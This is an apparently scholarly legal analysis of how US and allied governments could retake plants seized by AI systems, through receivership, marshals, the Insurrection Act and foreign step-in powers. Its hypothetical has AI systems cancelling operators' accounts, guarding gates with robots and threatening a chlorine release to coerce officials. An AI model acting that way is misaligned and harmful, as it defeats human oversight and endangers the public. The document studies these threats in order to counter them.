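In version A the government may not need to take possession of the plants, because it can order the owner to change how they run. If the owner refused, contempt penalties would probably work faster than forfeiture. Still, forfeiture would be more realistic here than in the other versions, because prosecutors could try to prove what the owner knew. The owner's refusal of a military order would also justify a seizure under section 18.

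Receivership is the best route in version B. The owners could consent to it, as the city of Jackson did, and a judge might then sign the order within a day. They could also give the receiver records, the names of contractors and any passwords that still worked. Forfeiture would give the owners a reason to stop cooperating, because they would lose their property even though they had reported the problem. The government should reserve forfeiture for property that the owners do not claim or that is clearly linked to a crime.

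Version C would need two court cases at once. The government would serve the American subsidiaries and ask for a receiver to run the plants. If it had evidence of hacking or another listed crime, it would also start an in rem action against the servers and any criminal proceeds. Both cases could proceed even if the holding company did not answer. The president would have no power to seize the plants just because their owner was foreign, although separate rules on foreign takeovers might apply if the holding company had bought them recently.

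### A receiver without the passwords

Suppose that nobody answers a racketeering suit in version C. The court enters a default judgment and appoints a receiver to reorganise the group. It also transfers title to the plants under Rule 70 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which lets it do this for property in its district without anyone signing a deed. By noon the receiver owns the plants and controls the bank accounts, and the gas supplier and shift managers have accepted the order.

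An operator at the power plant then enters a command to reduce output. The control system rejects it because the AI systems cancelled the operators' accounts overnight. The court's judgment changed who owns the plant but did not restore those accounts. The receiver can therefore dismiss every employee and sell the turbines, but cannot reduce their output.

San Francisco had a small version of this problem in July 2008, when Terry Childs, a network engineer, refused to give city officials the administrator passwords for the city's main computer network. The network kept running, but for 12 days nobody else could administer it, even though the city owned it. Childs gave up the passwords only after his arrest, when the mayor visited him in jail, but an AI system can't be jailed and so doesn't have that reason to give up a password.

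Truman's seizure avoided this difficulty because the steel companies' presidents agreed to keep managing the mills. The order appointing a Gulf receiver should therefore name the suppliers of the control systems, the firms that maintain the network and the workers who know the manual valves. It should direct the suppliers to create new administrator accounts and disable the old ones, and authorize marshals to admit the suppliers' engineers to the data centre and the plants at the same time.

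This might still fail if the AI systems had changed the control software or locked the suppliers out. Engineers would then have to disconnect the controllers from the network and reload them one at a time, which could take days. Meanwhile, the receiver could probably stop the chlorine plant with its hard-wired emergency switches, but could not run it.

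## Use police or armed force inside the United States

Engineers can use those emergency switches only if they can get into the plant. If the AI systems kept the gates locked, US marshals would normally open them. A federal statute requires marshals to enforce federal court orders, and they can call on other people for help. They can do this without an emergency declaration or soldiers.

### Marshals at a site run by machines

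A judge who appoints a receiver can direct marshals to get the receiver in, by force if necessary. FBI agents looking for evidence would use a search warrant. They normally have to knock, announce themselves and wait a reasonable time. The Supreme Court held in *Richards v. Wisconsin* (1997) that officers can skip this if they reasonably suspect that announcing themselves would be dangerous or would let someone destroy evidence. At the Gulf data centre, an announcement could give the AI systems time to erase their logs.

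*Brigham City v. Stuart* (2006) lets police enter a home without a warrant in an emergency to protect someone from serious injury. The same reasoning would let them enter the chlorine plant during a leak, but not then search the data centre for evidence.

The Constitution restricts force against people much more than force against machines. Under *Tennessee v. Garner* (1985), police cannot shoot a fleeing suspect who poses no serious threat. A security robot is the company's property, so officers can disable it if that is a reasonable way to carry out the order. However, the Supreme Court warned in *United States v. Ramirez* (1998) that unnecessary destruction during a search can violate the Fourth Amendment. The marshals would probably worry more about the physical danger, because a shot that stopped a robot could also puncture a chlorine pipe.

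Human guards who forcibly resisted a search warrant would commit a federal crime, and an instruction from the AI would not be a defence. Many would probably step aside, but the marshals would still need engineers to deal with the machines.

### When soldiers may enforce the law

If armed guards outnumbered the marshals, officials might ask for troops. The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 makes it a crime to use the Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force or Space Force to enforce the law, unless the Constitution or Congress expressly authorises it. The maximum sentence is two years in prison. Other statutes let the armed forces lend equipment, share information and give expert advice, but Defense Department rules generally bar soldiers from taking part in searches, seizures and arrests. For example, an Army engineer could show marshals how to disable a robot at the gate but could not arrest a guard.

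The Act does not cover the Coast Guard, which has its own police powers and could make arrests at the port terminal. It also does not cover the National Guard, the states' part-time military force, while a governor commands it. Lonsdorf (2025) reports in *SCOTUS rules Trump can't send National Guard to Chicago without governor's permission* that a deployment is legally different if the governor agrees to it, and that Louisiana's governor announced in December 2025 that he would send hundreds of Guard troops to New Orleans. In the Gulf case, asking the governor would probably be the quickest lawful way to get soldiers. The Guard also has computer specialists, whom Louisiana used in 2019 to help school districts recover from ransomware.

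### The 2025 and 2026 rulings

President Trump relied on section 12406 of Title 10 when he tried to use the National Guard without governors' consent. It lets a president take command of Guard units during a foreign invasion, during a rebellion, or when the president is unable to execute federal law "with the regular forces". The last two situations also matter in the Gulf case.

In *Trump v. Illinois* (2025), the Supreme Court considered Trump's call-up of 300 Illinois Guard members to protect immigration officers and federal buildings around Chicago. The statute he used allows a call-up when the president is "unable with the regular forces to execute the laws of the United ..." The government said "regular forces" meant civilian officers, but six justices thought it probably meant the military. The majority reasoned that a president can be "unable" to execute the laws with the military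 only where the military may lawfully execute them. The Posse Comitatus Act usually forbids that, so the president would first need some other legal authority to use the military this way. The government relied on an inherent power to protect federal staff and property, but it had also argued that such protection does not count as executing the laws. The court left the deployment blocked.

The ruling was preliminary and leaves two options open. Justice Kavanaugh, who agreed only with the result, wrote that it does not address the Insurrection Act or the president's long-asserted power to protect federal personnel and property with regular troops. He thought presidents might now use regular troops more often than the Guard. According to Just Security, both options survive, but the majority's reasoning creates significant obstacles to each. Trump withdrew the Guard from Illinois, California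 and Oregon, according to KIOS's *Behind the front lines of the legal battle* (2026).

In October 2026 a federal appeals court ruled 2–1 that Trump had also acted unlawfully when he took command of 4,000 California Guard members in 2025. The government had claimed there was a rebellion in Los Angeles. The court defined a rebellion as "a violent, armed, organized, open and avowed uprising against the government as a whole", according to the Los Angeles Times' *9th Circuit blocks path for Trump to again deploy national guard* (2026). The dissenting judge thought the court should not have decided the case because the government wanted to drop its appeal, FOX LA's *Trump's National Guard deployment to LA was unlawful, court rules* reports. The law professor Somin (2026) stresses in *Ninth Circuit Rules Trump Illegally Federalized National Guard in Los Angeles* that the court reviewed the president's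 judgment and gave it only limited deference. The decision does not bind courts on the Gulf Coast.

Nearly 3,000 Guard troops were still in Washington in October, when another appeals court heard a challenge to their deployment. A law professor quoted in AP (2026) says the president has much more discretion there because the capital is not a state. That case would therefore be a poor precedent for sending troops to Texas or Louisiana.

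### The Insurrection Act, section by section

The Insurrection Act is the main exception to the Posse Comitatus Act. Its five sections are short:

- Section 251 covers an insurrection against a state's government. The state's legislature must ask for help, or its governor if the legislature cannot meet, according to the U.S. Code's *Title 10* (2022).
- Section 252 needs no request. In the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* (2023), it applies when the president considers that "unlawful obstructions, combinations, or assemblages, or rebellion" make it impracticable to enforce federal law through the courts.
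- Section 253 also needs no request. It directs the president to suppress "any insurrection, domestic violence, unlawful combination, or conspiracy" that has one of two effects, as PolicyRisk's *Title 10, Armed Forces* (2026) sets out. Either it deprives people of constitutional rights that the state cannot or will not protect, or it obstructs federal law or the course of justice.
- Section 254 requires a proclamation that orders the insurgents to disperse and go home within a limited time.
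- Section 255 extends the Act to Guam and the US Virgin Islands.

George H. W. Bush was the last president to use the Insurrection Act, during the 1992 Los Angeles riots, at the governor's request. Trump repeatedly threatened to use it in 2026, most notably over Minneapolis (Lonsdorf, 2026, *Ex-national security officials work with locals on worst-case scenarios for midterms*). *How Trump could interfere in US midterm elections* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that he still declined to rule it out just before the November elections.

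### Whether its words fit an AI-run group

"Unlawful obstructions" probably fits the Gulf group best, because it describes an effect and does not mention people. Robots that kept marshals away from a control room could be an obstruction even if no human had ordered it. But a judge might read the phrase together with "combinations" and "assemblages" and conclude that an obstruction must also involve people. The proclamation in section 254 supports that reading, because it orders insurgents to disperse and go home, which assumes they are people.

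"Combination" and "conspiracy" traditionally mean that two or more people have joined for an unlawful purpose. Guards who agreed to keep the marshals out would qualify, even if the AI systems had planned everything, but operators who kept the turbines running for their wages would not. AI agents working together would qualify only if a court treated them as people. The government's argument would therefore be weaker if the guards resigned and left the site to the robots, even though the site might then be more dangerous.

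In the Insurrection Act, "domestic violence" means riots and similar disorder within a state. Deliberately releasing chlorine into a town could qualify, but locking a gate does not. "Rebellion" is the hardest word to apply. The California case defined it for section 12406, but a court could apply the same definition to the Insurrection Act. That definition requires a rising against the government as a whole, which would not cover a group that resisted one court order while still paying its taxes.

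A president might argue that courts cannot review a decision to invoke the Insurrection Act. In *Martin v. Mott* (1827), the Supreme Court treated the president's decision that an emergency justified calling out the militia as conclusive. *Trump v. Illinois* left open whether judges can review such findings. Homeland Security News Wire's *Presidential Discretion and the Insurrection Act* predicts that courts will have to decide what the Act's terms mean and how much deference the president gets. Government lawyers should prepare evidence as if a judge will read it, including a record of what the marshals tried and why it failed.

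### Narrower military powers

A more specific law, section 282 of Title 10, might apply to a chlorine plant. It lets the attorney general ask for military help in an emergency involving a weapon of mass destruction. The attorney general and the defense secretary must both find that the emergency exists. The threat must be serious, and civilian agencies must lack the expertise to deal with it in time. Troops can then operate equipment to monitor, contain, disable or dispose of the weapon. They generally cannot make arrests or search for evidence unless this is necessary for the immediate protection of life and civilian officers cannot do it.

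This help must support the enforcement of particular criminal laws, including the ban on chemical weapons. Chlorine kept for industrial use is not a weapon under that ban, but it can become one if somebody uses it, or threatens to use it, to hurt people. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court refused to apply the ban to a woman who had put chemicals on a rival's door handle. A threat to poison a town is much closer to what Congress had in mind. Intent is again a difficulty, because the crime requires that someone acted knowingly. But Section 282 does not require a conviction, or even a suspect, before troops help, so officials could probably act before the question of the AI's state of mind is settled.

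A local military commander can act even sooner. A Defense Department directive allows an "immediate response" to save lives or prevent great property damage if a civil authority asks for help and there is no time to get approval from higher authority. The commander must reassess the need within 72 hours. Soldiers from a nearby base could evacuate residents and treat casualties, but the directive does not let them force civilians to do anything. A separate rule in the directive covers riots and other sudden, large-scale civil disturbances when the president cannot be reached in time, but a chemical leak is not a civil disturbance.

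If the group used drones to watch or harass the marshals, the Justice Department and the Department of Homeland Security could jam, seize or destroy the drones under section 124n of Title 6. The law covers certain federal operations, including an active investigation at a particular place and time. The military's counter-drone statute mainly protects bases and other defence sites. Neither law applies to robots on the ground.

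Cyber Command, the military's hacking force, may be best able to take over the data centre, but it has little authority to do so. Congress authorised it to disrupt attacks by Russia, China, North Korea and Iran in foreign cyberspace. The Gulf servers are on American soil and belong to a company, so breaking into them to enforce a court order would raise problems under the Posse Comitatus Act and the Fourth Amendment. The FBI could instead get a warrant and ask military specialists for advice. This would take longer, but an FBI agent could then explain the operation to a judge.

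### Authorisations for the use of military force

No existing authorisation for the use of military force would cover the Gulf group. The 2001 law applies to the nations, organisations and persons behind the September 11 attacks, and presidents have extended it to forces that joined al-Qaeda's fight. An AI-run company might count as an organisation, but it would have no connection to the attacks or al-Qaeda. Congress repealed the 1991 and 2002 Iraq authorisations in December 2025. The war with Iran would not authorise force against the group unless it was fighting for Iran, in which case it would no longer be a non-state actor.

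Presidents also claim a constitutional power to repel sudden attacks without waiting for Congress. The Supreme Court accepted a version of this power in the *Prize Cases* (1863), which concerned the Civil War blockade. The group has attacked nobody, so the power is not available yet. International law has its own test for self-defence if the threat comes from abroad.

### From a locked gate to a chlorine threat

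If guards and robots merely refused to let the receiver in, the marshals would return with more officers, bolt cutters and a court order naming the guards. If that failed, the governor could send state police and then the National Guard. A president who skipped these steps would struggle to show that the courts could not enforce the law.

Suppose the AI systems email the marshals a threat to open the chlorine valves unless everyone leaves. Officers could enter without a warrant, and the attorney general could ask for a military chemical team. But troops storming the plant might cause a chlorine release. Officials should first move people out of the area and keep communicating with the AI systems while workers try to close the tank valves by hand.

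| Change of fact | What it unlocks | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Gates stay locked | Forced entry by marshals under a court order | Soldiers making arrests under federal command |
| Guards attack the marshals | Arrests for assault; the governor's Guard; arguably regular troops to protect the marshals | The Insurrection Act, if civilian officers can still cope |
| Officers and the governor's Guard repeatedly fail | Sections 252 and 253 of the Insurrection Act | Treating the group as a wartime enemy |
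| The AI threatens a release | Entry without a warrant; military chemical teams under section 282; emergency help from nearby bases | Routine arrests and searches by those teams |
| The group carries out a large attack | Arguably the president's power to repel it | Force that continues after the danger has passed |

In version A, a threat from the AI systems would probably be the owner's crime, and officers could arrest the owner and demand that the systems stand down. In version B, the owners could consent to entry and dismiss the guards in writing. Guards who stayed would find it hard to claim they were only protecting their employer's property. In version C, nobody could consent to entry or dismiss the guards, so the marshals would need a court order or an emergency for each site.

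### The objection to wider powers

Under Version C, Congress might be tempted to rewrite the Insurrection Act so that it clearly covered machines. Congress widened the Act in 2006 to let presidents use troops after natural disasters and terrorist attacks, but reversed the change in 2008, according to notes in the U.S. Code. Governors had objected that the 2006 change weakened their control of the National Guard.

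The civil-liberties objection is that a president could use a power written for rogue AI against almost anyone. Many ordinary companies let software run their equipment, and outsiders cannot easily check whether humans are still in charge. Law Dork reports that even Justice Alito, who would have allowed the Chicago deployment, noted that the country has "traditionally been wary of using soldiers as domestic police". Before the 2026 elections, retired officers were helping local officials prepare in case troops were sent to polling stations, which would be illegal.

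The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, makes a similar argument about governors, fearing that talk of catastrophic AI will make emergency powers seem normal before there is an emergency. It proposes that a declaration require objective findings, for example from technical experts independent of the company involved, and expire after a short period, such as 14 days, unless the legislature approves it. It would also bar governors from commandeering property in an AI emergency, which would remove one of the stronger state powers in the Gulf case.

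Supporters of wider powers can reply that chlorine spreads in minutes, and that a law which depends on human conspirators fails when there are none. On speed, Cato notes that its limits would still let a governor respond in the first hours. The objection about conspirators is stronger, but it supports only a small change. Congress could amend section 282 to cover a chemical threat that no human made, while keeping its limits on arrests and searches. A military chemical team could then reach the valves, and the president would gain no new reason to send troops into a city.

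## Ask allied governments to use their own powers

If the Gulf group had property abroad, the US government would have to ask other governments to use their own laws, because American marshals and soldiers cannot break into a data centre in England or replace the directors of a Dutch company. Some of those laws go further than American ones because they let a government step in and run ordinary private plants in peacetime.

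| Power | Trigger | Who decides | What they may order | Time limit | Compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK: Civil Contingencies Act 2004 | Threat of serious damage to human welfare, the environment or security | Senior ministers, then Parliament | Almost anything, including requisition | 30 days, renewable | Optional |
| UK: Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act 2025 | Steelmaking assets in England at risk of going out of use | Business secretary | Directions, then control of the assets | None | Optional |
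| Netherlands: Goods Availability Act | Risk to essential goods in an emergency | Economy minister | In the one known case, a veto over company decisions | One year in that case | A claim under general law may be possible |
| Netherlands: Enterprise Chamber | Good reason to doubt how a company is run | A court in Amsterdam | New directors; custody of shares | Until the case ends | None automatically |
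| Germany: Energy Security Act | An energy company may fail in its tasks, which threatens supply | Economy ministry | Trusteeship | 6 months, renewable | None automatically; required for expropriation |
| Australia: ministerial direction | Security risk to critical infrastructure | Home affairs minister | A specific act or restraint | Set in the direction | If it amounts to acquiring property |
| Australia: intervention | Serious cyber incident | Three ministers | Government access to the computers | 20 days, with a new authorisation possible | If it amounts to acquiring property |
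| Canada: Emergencies Act (public order) | Grave security threat that no other law can handle | Federal cabinet, then Parliament | Control of public utilities, among other measures | 30 days, renewable | Reasonable compensation for losses |
| South Korea: emergency shutdown | Urgent danger to life or physical safety | Heads of central government agencies | A stop to the technology or service | None stated | None stated |
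| EU: AI Act | A developer's breach, or a serious systemic risk | European Commission | Restriction, withdrawal or recall of a general-purpose model | None | None |
| EU: NIS2 and critical-entities directives | Breach of security or resilience duties | National authorities | Inspections and corrective orders | Until the breach ends | None |

### British Steel

In April 2025 the UK government feared that Jingye, the Chinese owner of British Steel, would let the last two blast furnaces in Scunthorpe go cold for lack of raw materials. A cold furnace is very hard to restart, so Parliament met on a Saturday and passed the *Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act 2025* in one day. The government then secured coal and iron ore, and the workers kept making steel while Jingye remained the owner.

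Under the Act, the business secretary can direct a steel company to hire staff, appoint officers or pay suppliers. If the company disobeys, or might disobey, the business secretary can do anything with the assets that the company could do, and the law treats this as the company's own act. Officials can enter the site by force and require help from anyone on the premises and anyone who deals with the assets or the company.

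This duty to help would be very useful in the Gulf case, where a court-appointed receiver might own the power plant but lack the passwords. A British minister could order the supplier of the control system to create new accounts, and a supplier who refused without a reasonable excuse would face up to two years in prison. The minister would not need a judge's approval or a manager's consent, and could recover the costs from the company or others in its corporate group.

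The Act covers only steelmakers, and only if their equipment has stopped or may stop. It might not cover an AI-run plant that never stopped, though that depends on how the situation appears to the minister. Parliament could pass a similar law for a power or chemical plant in a day, if officials had a draft ready.

The Constitution Society's *Anything but Ironclad* objects that the Act contains "disguised legislation" that avoids parliamentary scrutiny. The objection is reasonable, because the Act has no expiry date and lets ministers decide whether to create a compensation scheme. However, the government promised Parliament an update every four weeks and said in May 2025 that it was preparing compensation rules (Hansard, *Written Statements*, 2025).

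The government found it easier to take control than to give it up. In June 2026 MPs were considering a bill that would let it nationalise steel companies. According to Beyond the Vote's *Steel Industry (Nationalisation) Bill Committee* (2026), the main powers would last two years unless Parliament renewed them, and MPs rejected a proposal to require a Commons vote before compensation and financial assistance exceeded £500 million.

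### The UK's other powers and the AI shutdown amendment

The Civil Contingencies Act covers every industry. If an event threatens to cut off energy or water, for example, ministers can make regulations to requisition, confiscate or destroy property. They must be satisfied that the need is urgent and that existing law might not work in time. The regulations lapse seven days after ministers present them to Parliament unless both houses approve them. No government has used these powers, even during the pandemic.

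Insolvency law is probably more practical. After investigating a company, the business secretary can ask a court to wind it up in the public interest, and the court can immediately appoint a provisional liquidator to take control. British Steel went into liquidation in May 2019, and the Official Receiver, a public official, kept the Scunthorpe works running until Jingye bought them in March 2020. The managers and workers cooperated, so the case does not show what a liquidator could do about an AI system that refused to give up control.

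In 2026 some MPs tried to create a power specifically for AI by amending the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would bring data centres under UK cyber regulation for the first time. Their amendment, reproduced in Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), would have let ministers make regulations giving themselves "last-resort powers" to shut down data centres or the AI systems in them. To use these powers, ministers would have needed reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had helped compromise an important computer network and that this posed a catastrophic risk, such as large-scale disruption to infrastructure.

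The amendment covered practical matters that are missing from most other laws. It would have required data centres to install shutdown equipment, keep a secure line to the government and hold regular drills. Before restarting, they would have had to report the incident and take steps to prevent another. Perez surveyed forty instruments and found that none had complete rules on when a stopped system may restart.

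MPs debated the amendment on 16 June 2026 but did not vote on it. The three votes that day were on other proposals, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). Beyond the Vote's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Remaining Stages* (2026) shows that the last vote was on sharing data with countries that cannot guarantee a fair trial.

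Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, then proposed a broader version in the House of Lords that would also have covered companies providing AI systems on a large scale, according to UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026). Because of a numbering mistake in the draft, the duty to explain a shutdown and tell the operator about its right to go to court refers to the subsection on criminal penalties instead of the one on closing premises. Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill* reports that the government resisted the proposal on the ground that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off". *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reports another criticism, that British firms would still rely too much on foreign technology. The bill was still before Parliament in late October, and neither house is known to have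 adopted the shutdown power.

The government has proposed a narrower power of its own. Ministers could order certain operators to stop using, disable or remove another company's products or services for national security reasons, according to UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee* (2026). Ministers could perhaps use this power to make a power company stop using an outside developer's model, but the power would not cover a model the company had built itself.

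In October the UK government added proposals to help it learn how AI cyber incidents happen, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) describes a clause that would let officials inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world. Inspections might reveal a dangerous system earlier, but someone would still need the power to stop it.

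### Nexperia and the Amsterdam court

Nexperia, a chipmaker based in Nijmegen, the Netherlands, belongs to the Chinese company Wingtech. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, used the Goods Availability Act, a little-known 1952 law, to gain a veto over major decisions at Nexperia while allowing normal production to continue. He feared that the company would move technology and production out of Europe, leaving the continent without essential chips in an emergency.

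The next day Nexperia's senior managers went to the Enterprise Chamber, a court in Amsterdam that deals with company disputes. The court suspended the chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, the same day. After a hearing on 6 October it kept him suspended, appointed an independent director with a deciding vote and placed all but one of Nexperia's shares in custody. It was concerned about a conflict of interest, because Nexperia had ordered more silicon wafers than it needed from another company that Zhang controlled. In February 2026 the court ordered a full investigation and kept the measures in place.

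The court can order an investigation if there are well-founded reasons to doubt a company's policy or management, even without proof of a crime or an immediate danger. It can also impose temporary measures while the case continues. A company whose directors could not overrule its software might meet this test even if it had broken no industrial rule. American regulators have no equivalent power over a plant that passes every inspection.

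Large shareholders and trade unions can bring a case. The advocate general, a public official at the court, can also bring one in the public interest. A Dutch company with no working managers could therefore still be taken to court. Dutch courts have not decided whether control by AI alone is a reason to doubt a company's management. The Enterprise Chamber has no such power over foreign companies.

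The measures gave new people control of Nexperia in Nijmegen but not of its factory in Dongguan, China. The company's Chinese unit told its staff to follow local managers and said they could refuse outside instructions.

### Rosneft's refineries in Germany

After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Germany changed its Energy Security Act to let the government place an energy company in trusteeship. The owner keeps its shares, but a trustee can vote them, replace managers and give instructions. In September 2022 the government made the Federal Network Agency, which regulates energy networks, the trustee of two German subsidiaries of the Russian oil company Rosneft. The subsidiaries owned stakes in three refineries and about 12% of Germany's refining capacity. The government repeatedly renewed the trusteeship, which continued into 2026.

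Rosneft challenged the order, but the Federal Administrative Court upheld it in March 2023. The court accepted that banks, suppliers and other partners might stop dealing with the subsidiaries, which would threaten fuel supplies. It also accepted that the government could act without first hearing Rosneft, because a warning might have given the company time to move money out of the country.

A German trustee could appoint human managers to a power plant that had none. But the government would have to show that the company might fail in its tasks and that this threatened supply. If the AI systems delivered electricity reliably, the government would have to rely on evidence that nobody could intervene when something went wrong. The Act would not cover a chlorine plant unless its owner also operated critical energy infrastructure.

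Germany can also use its foreign trade law when it doesn't know who controls a company. In spring 2022 the Russian gas company Gazprom tried to give up its German subsidiary, and an obscure Russian firm appeared as the new owner. Within days the government made its network agency the subsidiary's trustee, partly because it could not establish who was behind the deal. The case is a useful precedent for version C, though the government relied on breaches of its foreign investment rules, which the Gulf group might not have committed.

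### Australian access to computers and South Korea's shutdown rule

Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act lets the Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cyber intelligence agency, act directly on a private company's computers in response to an incident. Its staff can enter premises, connect to a system, change or remove data and programs, or disconnect the system. The home affairs minister must authorise this, with the agreement of the prime minister and the defence minister, after finding that the company is unwilling or unable to deal with the incident. The agency is not publicly known to have used the power.

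Direct access would be useful at a plant with no human manager, because the agency would not need anyone inside to cooperate. Its experts might be able to restore the workers' accounts, but they could not run the plant as a business. The Act also requires a cyber incident, which generally means unauthorised access or interference, as it does in US law, so the owners in version B might first have to withdraw the AI systems' authority.

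The home affairs minister can separately direct an infrastructure company to do or stop doing something because of a security risk. This takes longer because the minister needs an adverse security assessment from the domestic intelligence agency and must first try to reach an agreement with the company. Officials could use this power to require manual controls before a crisis, but only if someone at the company could carry out the direction.

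Perez identifies Article 60 of South Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, which covers the "emergency shutdown" of intelligent information services. The head of a central government agency can ask a developer, user or provider to stop a system if this is necessary to prevent urgent harm to people. The recipient must comply unless there is a good reason to refuse. This is one of the few existing laws that expressly deal with stopping AI, but it helps little if the AI controls the only office that could receive the request.

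### The Canadian rulings on emergency powers

Canada's Emergencies Act was tested in court after the government used it in February 2022 against truckers and other protesters who were blocking central Ottawa and several border crossings. The government banned certain gatherings, required towing companies to help, and had banks freeze accounts without court orders. It ended the emergency after nine days.

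A public inquiry concluded in 2023 that the government had met the legal threshold, but its head said he reached that conclusion reluctantly. In January 2024 a Federal Court judge disagreed, ruling that the government had acted unreasonably because other laws could have dealt with the protests and the evidence did not show the kind of threat the Act requires. He also found violations of free expression and of the protection against unreasonable searches. The Federal Court of Appeal upheld the decision in January 2026.

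The rulings would make the Act difficult to use against an AI-run plant. The cabinet can take control of public utilities in a public order emergency, but the most relevant definition of a security threat requires serious violence for a political, religious or ideological purpose. A system that ignored its owners would have no such purpose. A public welfare emergency, which covers accidents and pollution, would suit a chlorine release better and would let the cabinet requisition property. The cabinet would still have to show that no other Canadian law was adequate.

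### European Union law

Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can ask a developer to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. It can fine a developer that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Like an order to an American developer, these measures might not stop a copy of the model on the group's own machines.

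The Act deals more directly with AI that helps run infrastructure, but its rules for such high-risk systems did not yet apply in December 2026. They require a "'stop' button or a similar procedure", and Perez complains that they don't specify who may press it, when, or what counts as a safe state. Once the rules apply, national authorities will be able to demand changes to a high-risk system that meets every requirement but still endangers people. They could require a power company to restore human control, but the Act does not let officials run the plant if the company fails to.

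NIS2, the EU's main cybersecurity directive, requires important companies to manage cyber risks and to give authorities an early warning of a serious incident within 24 hours. Authorities can inspect a company, issue binding instructions and appoint someone to monitor compliance. As a last resort, they can have a chief executive temporarily barred from managing the company, though that would achieve little at a plant where the chief executive had no influence.

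The critical-entities directive requires governments to identify organisations that provide essential services and to make them prepare for disruption. Sharma and Pursiainen list its 11 sectors, which include energy, transport and digital infrastructure but not chemicals. A separate chlorine plant would therefore probably fall outside the directive.

Neither directive allows a takeover, because both set common minimum standards for companies that still have managers. The EU treaties leave national security and the rules on property ownership to the member states, so a country that wants a step-in power has to create its own, as Germany and the Netherlands have done.

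### Which system would best reach a plant without managers

The list below ranks existing laws by how well they would work if each country had a mix of plants like the Gulf group's.

1. **Netherlands.** The Enterprise Chamber can act over poor management alone, covers companies in any industry and can supply a human director within a day.
2. **Germany.** A trustee can replace managers quickly, and the courts have upheld this, but the strongest power covers only energy.
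3. **Australia.** The government's experts can work on the computers without the company's help, but only after a serious cyber incident, and they cannot manage the plant.
4. **United Kingdom.** A liquidator could take over the company, and emergency regulations could cover any plant, but both would be untested against AI. The power used at British Steel would put the UK first if it covered other industries.
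5. **Canada.** The government could take control of a utility, but the courts have read the conditions strictly.
6. **South Korea.** Officials can demand a shutdown, but somebody has to receive and carry out the demand.
7. **European Union.** The Commission can act against a model's developer, and has no power to put anyone in charge of a plant.

The Dutch and Australian powers would work best together. A court-appointed director could authorise engineers to enter the control system, and the engineers could then put the director's instructions into effect.

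### Three allies and the Gulf group in one week

Suppose the Gulf group's foreign customers are in the Netherlands, Germany and the UK, and the group has a subsidiary in each country. The Dutch company holds the group's foreign contracts and, in version C, is also the parent of the whole group. The German company owns a small power plant, and the British one owns a data centre with a copy of the AI.

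| Country | Days 1–2 | Days 3–7 | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | The advocate general applies to the Enterprise Chamber, which suspends the directors and appoints a new one | After a hearing, a custodian takes over the shares | The AI systems ignore the new director |
| Germany | The economy ministry collects evidence of a danger to supply | The ministry appoints the network agency as trustee | The plant has always run reliably |
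| UK | Investigators demand the company's records and find the technicians who can enter the data centre | A court appoints a provisional liquidator, who has the servers disconnected and keeps them as evidence | A week may be too short for the investigation |

The timetable is realistic for the Netherlands, where the court completed the same steps in the Nexperia case between 1 and 7 October 2025, but optimistic for the UK.

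The Dutch case would help American officials most. In version C, nobody in the United States could consent to a search or dismiss the guards. The new Dutch director could use the parent company's rights to appoint directors at the American subsidiaries, and those directors could do both. Officials would not need to seize anything, though the new directors would still need engineers to regain control of the equipment.

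In version B, the American owners could themselves appoint new directors at the foreign subsidiaries, so allied governments would mainly need to enforce their decisions. In version A, the owner could order every subsidiary to comply, and the allies might only need to confirm that each one did.

### Supply disruption and retaliation

On 4 October 2025, China responded to the Nexperia order by banning exports of certain chips from the company's Chinese operations. Nexperia makes basic chips that carmakers use in large numbers, and about 70% of its products go through China for final processing. Honda stopped work at a factory in Mexico, and other manufacturers warned of shortages. China allowed some exports again in November after talks with the United States. Karremans suspended his order on 19 November, but the court's measures remained in place.

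Supplies did not fully recover, because the two halves of the company kept fighting over payments and wafer deliveries. Karremans had acted to protect Europe's chip supply, but within weeks European factories were running short of chips. He may still have prevented a permanent loss of technology, but he had no power over the factory that finished most of the products.

American involvement made the dispute worse. Court documents showed that US officials had told the Dutch months earlier that Nexperia would probably have to replace its chief executive to avoid American export restrictions. China could therefore present the Dutch action as a response to US pressure, even though the court had its own reasons. In the Gulf case, each ally should rely on its own evidence and be able to explain its decision without citing a US request.

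Russia retaliated against companies instead of exports. In April 2023 President Vladimir Putin placed the Russian subsidiaries of Germany's Uniper and Finland's Fortum under temporary state management, and called this a response to unfriendly acts abroad. The Gulf group is not a state company, so a government would have less reason to defend it, unless the parent's home country feared losing taxes or investment.

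The group's AI systems could themselves stop deliveries to customers in all three countries, or threaten to shut down the Gulf power plant unless the Dutch court withdrew its order. Allied officials should therefore check customers' stocks before acting, and American engineers should be ready to run the plants by hand. The Dutch court should wait until the afternoon to issue its order, because 9 a.m. in Amsterdam is about 2 a.m. on the Gulf Coast, when few engineers would be on site.

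## Act across borders under international law

Allied officials would be acting on their own territory under their own law, but the Gulf group might also have a data centre in a country unwilling to help. A state may not exercise its power on another state's territory without permission, as an international court held in the *Lotus* case (1927), and an American warrant would not change this. Gruetzemacher writes that a system established in several countries would require "coordination or unilateral violations of other nations' sovereignty", but does not examine when a violation might be lawful.

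### Cooperation and how long it takes

The times in this table are rough estimates.

| Route | What US officials could get | Realistic time | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent of the host government | Anything the host's own law allows, including a shutdown | Hours or days | The host can set conditions or change its mind |
| Preservation request under the Budapest Convention | A copy of data that the holder may not delete | Hours or days | Officials cannot read the data yet |
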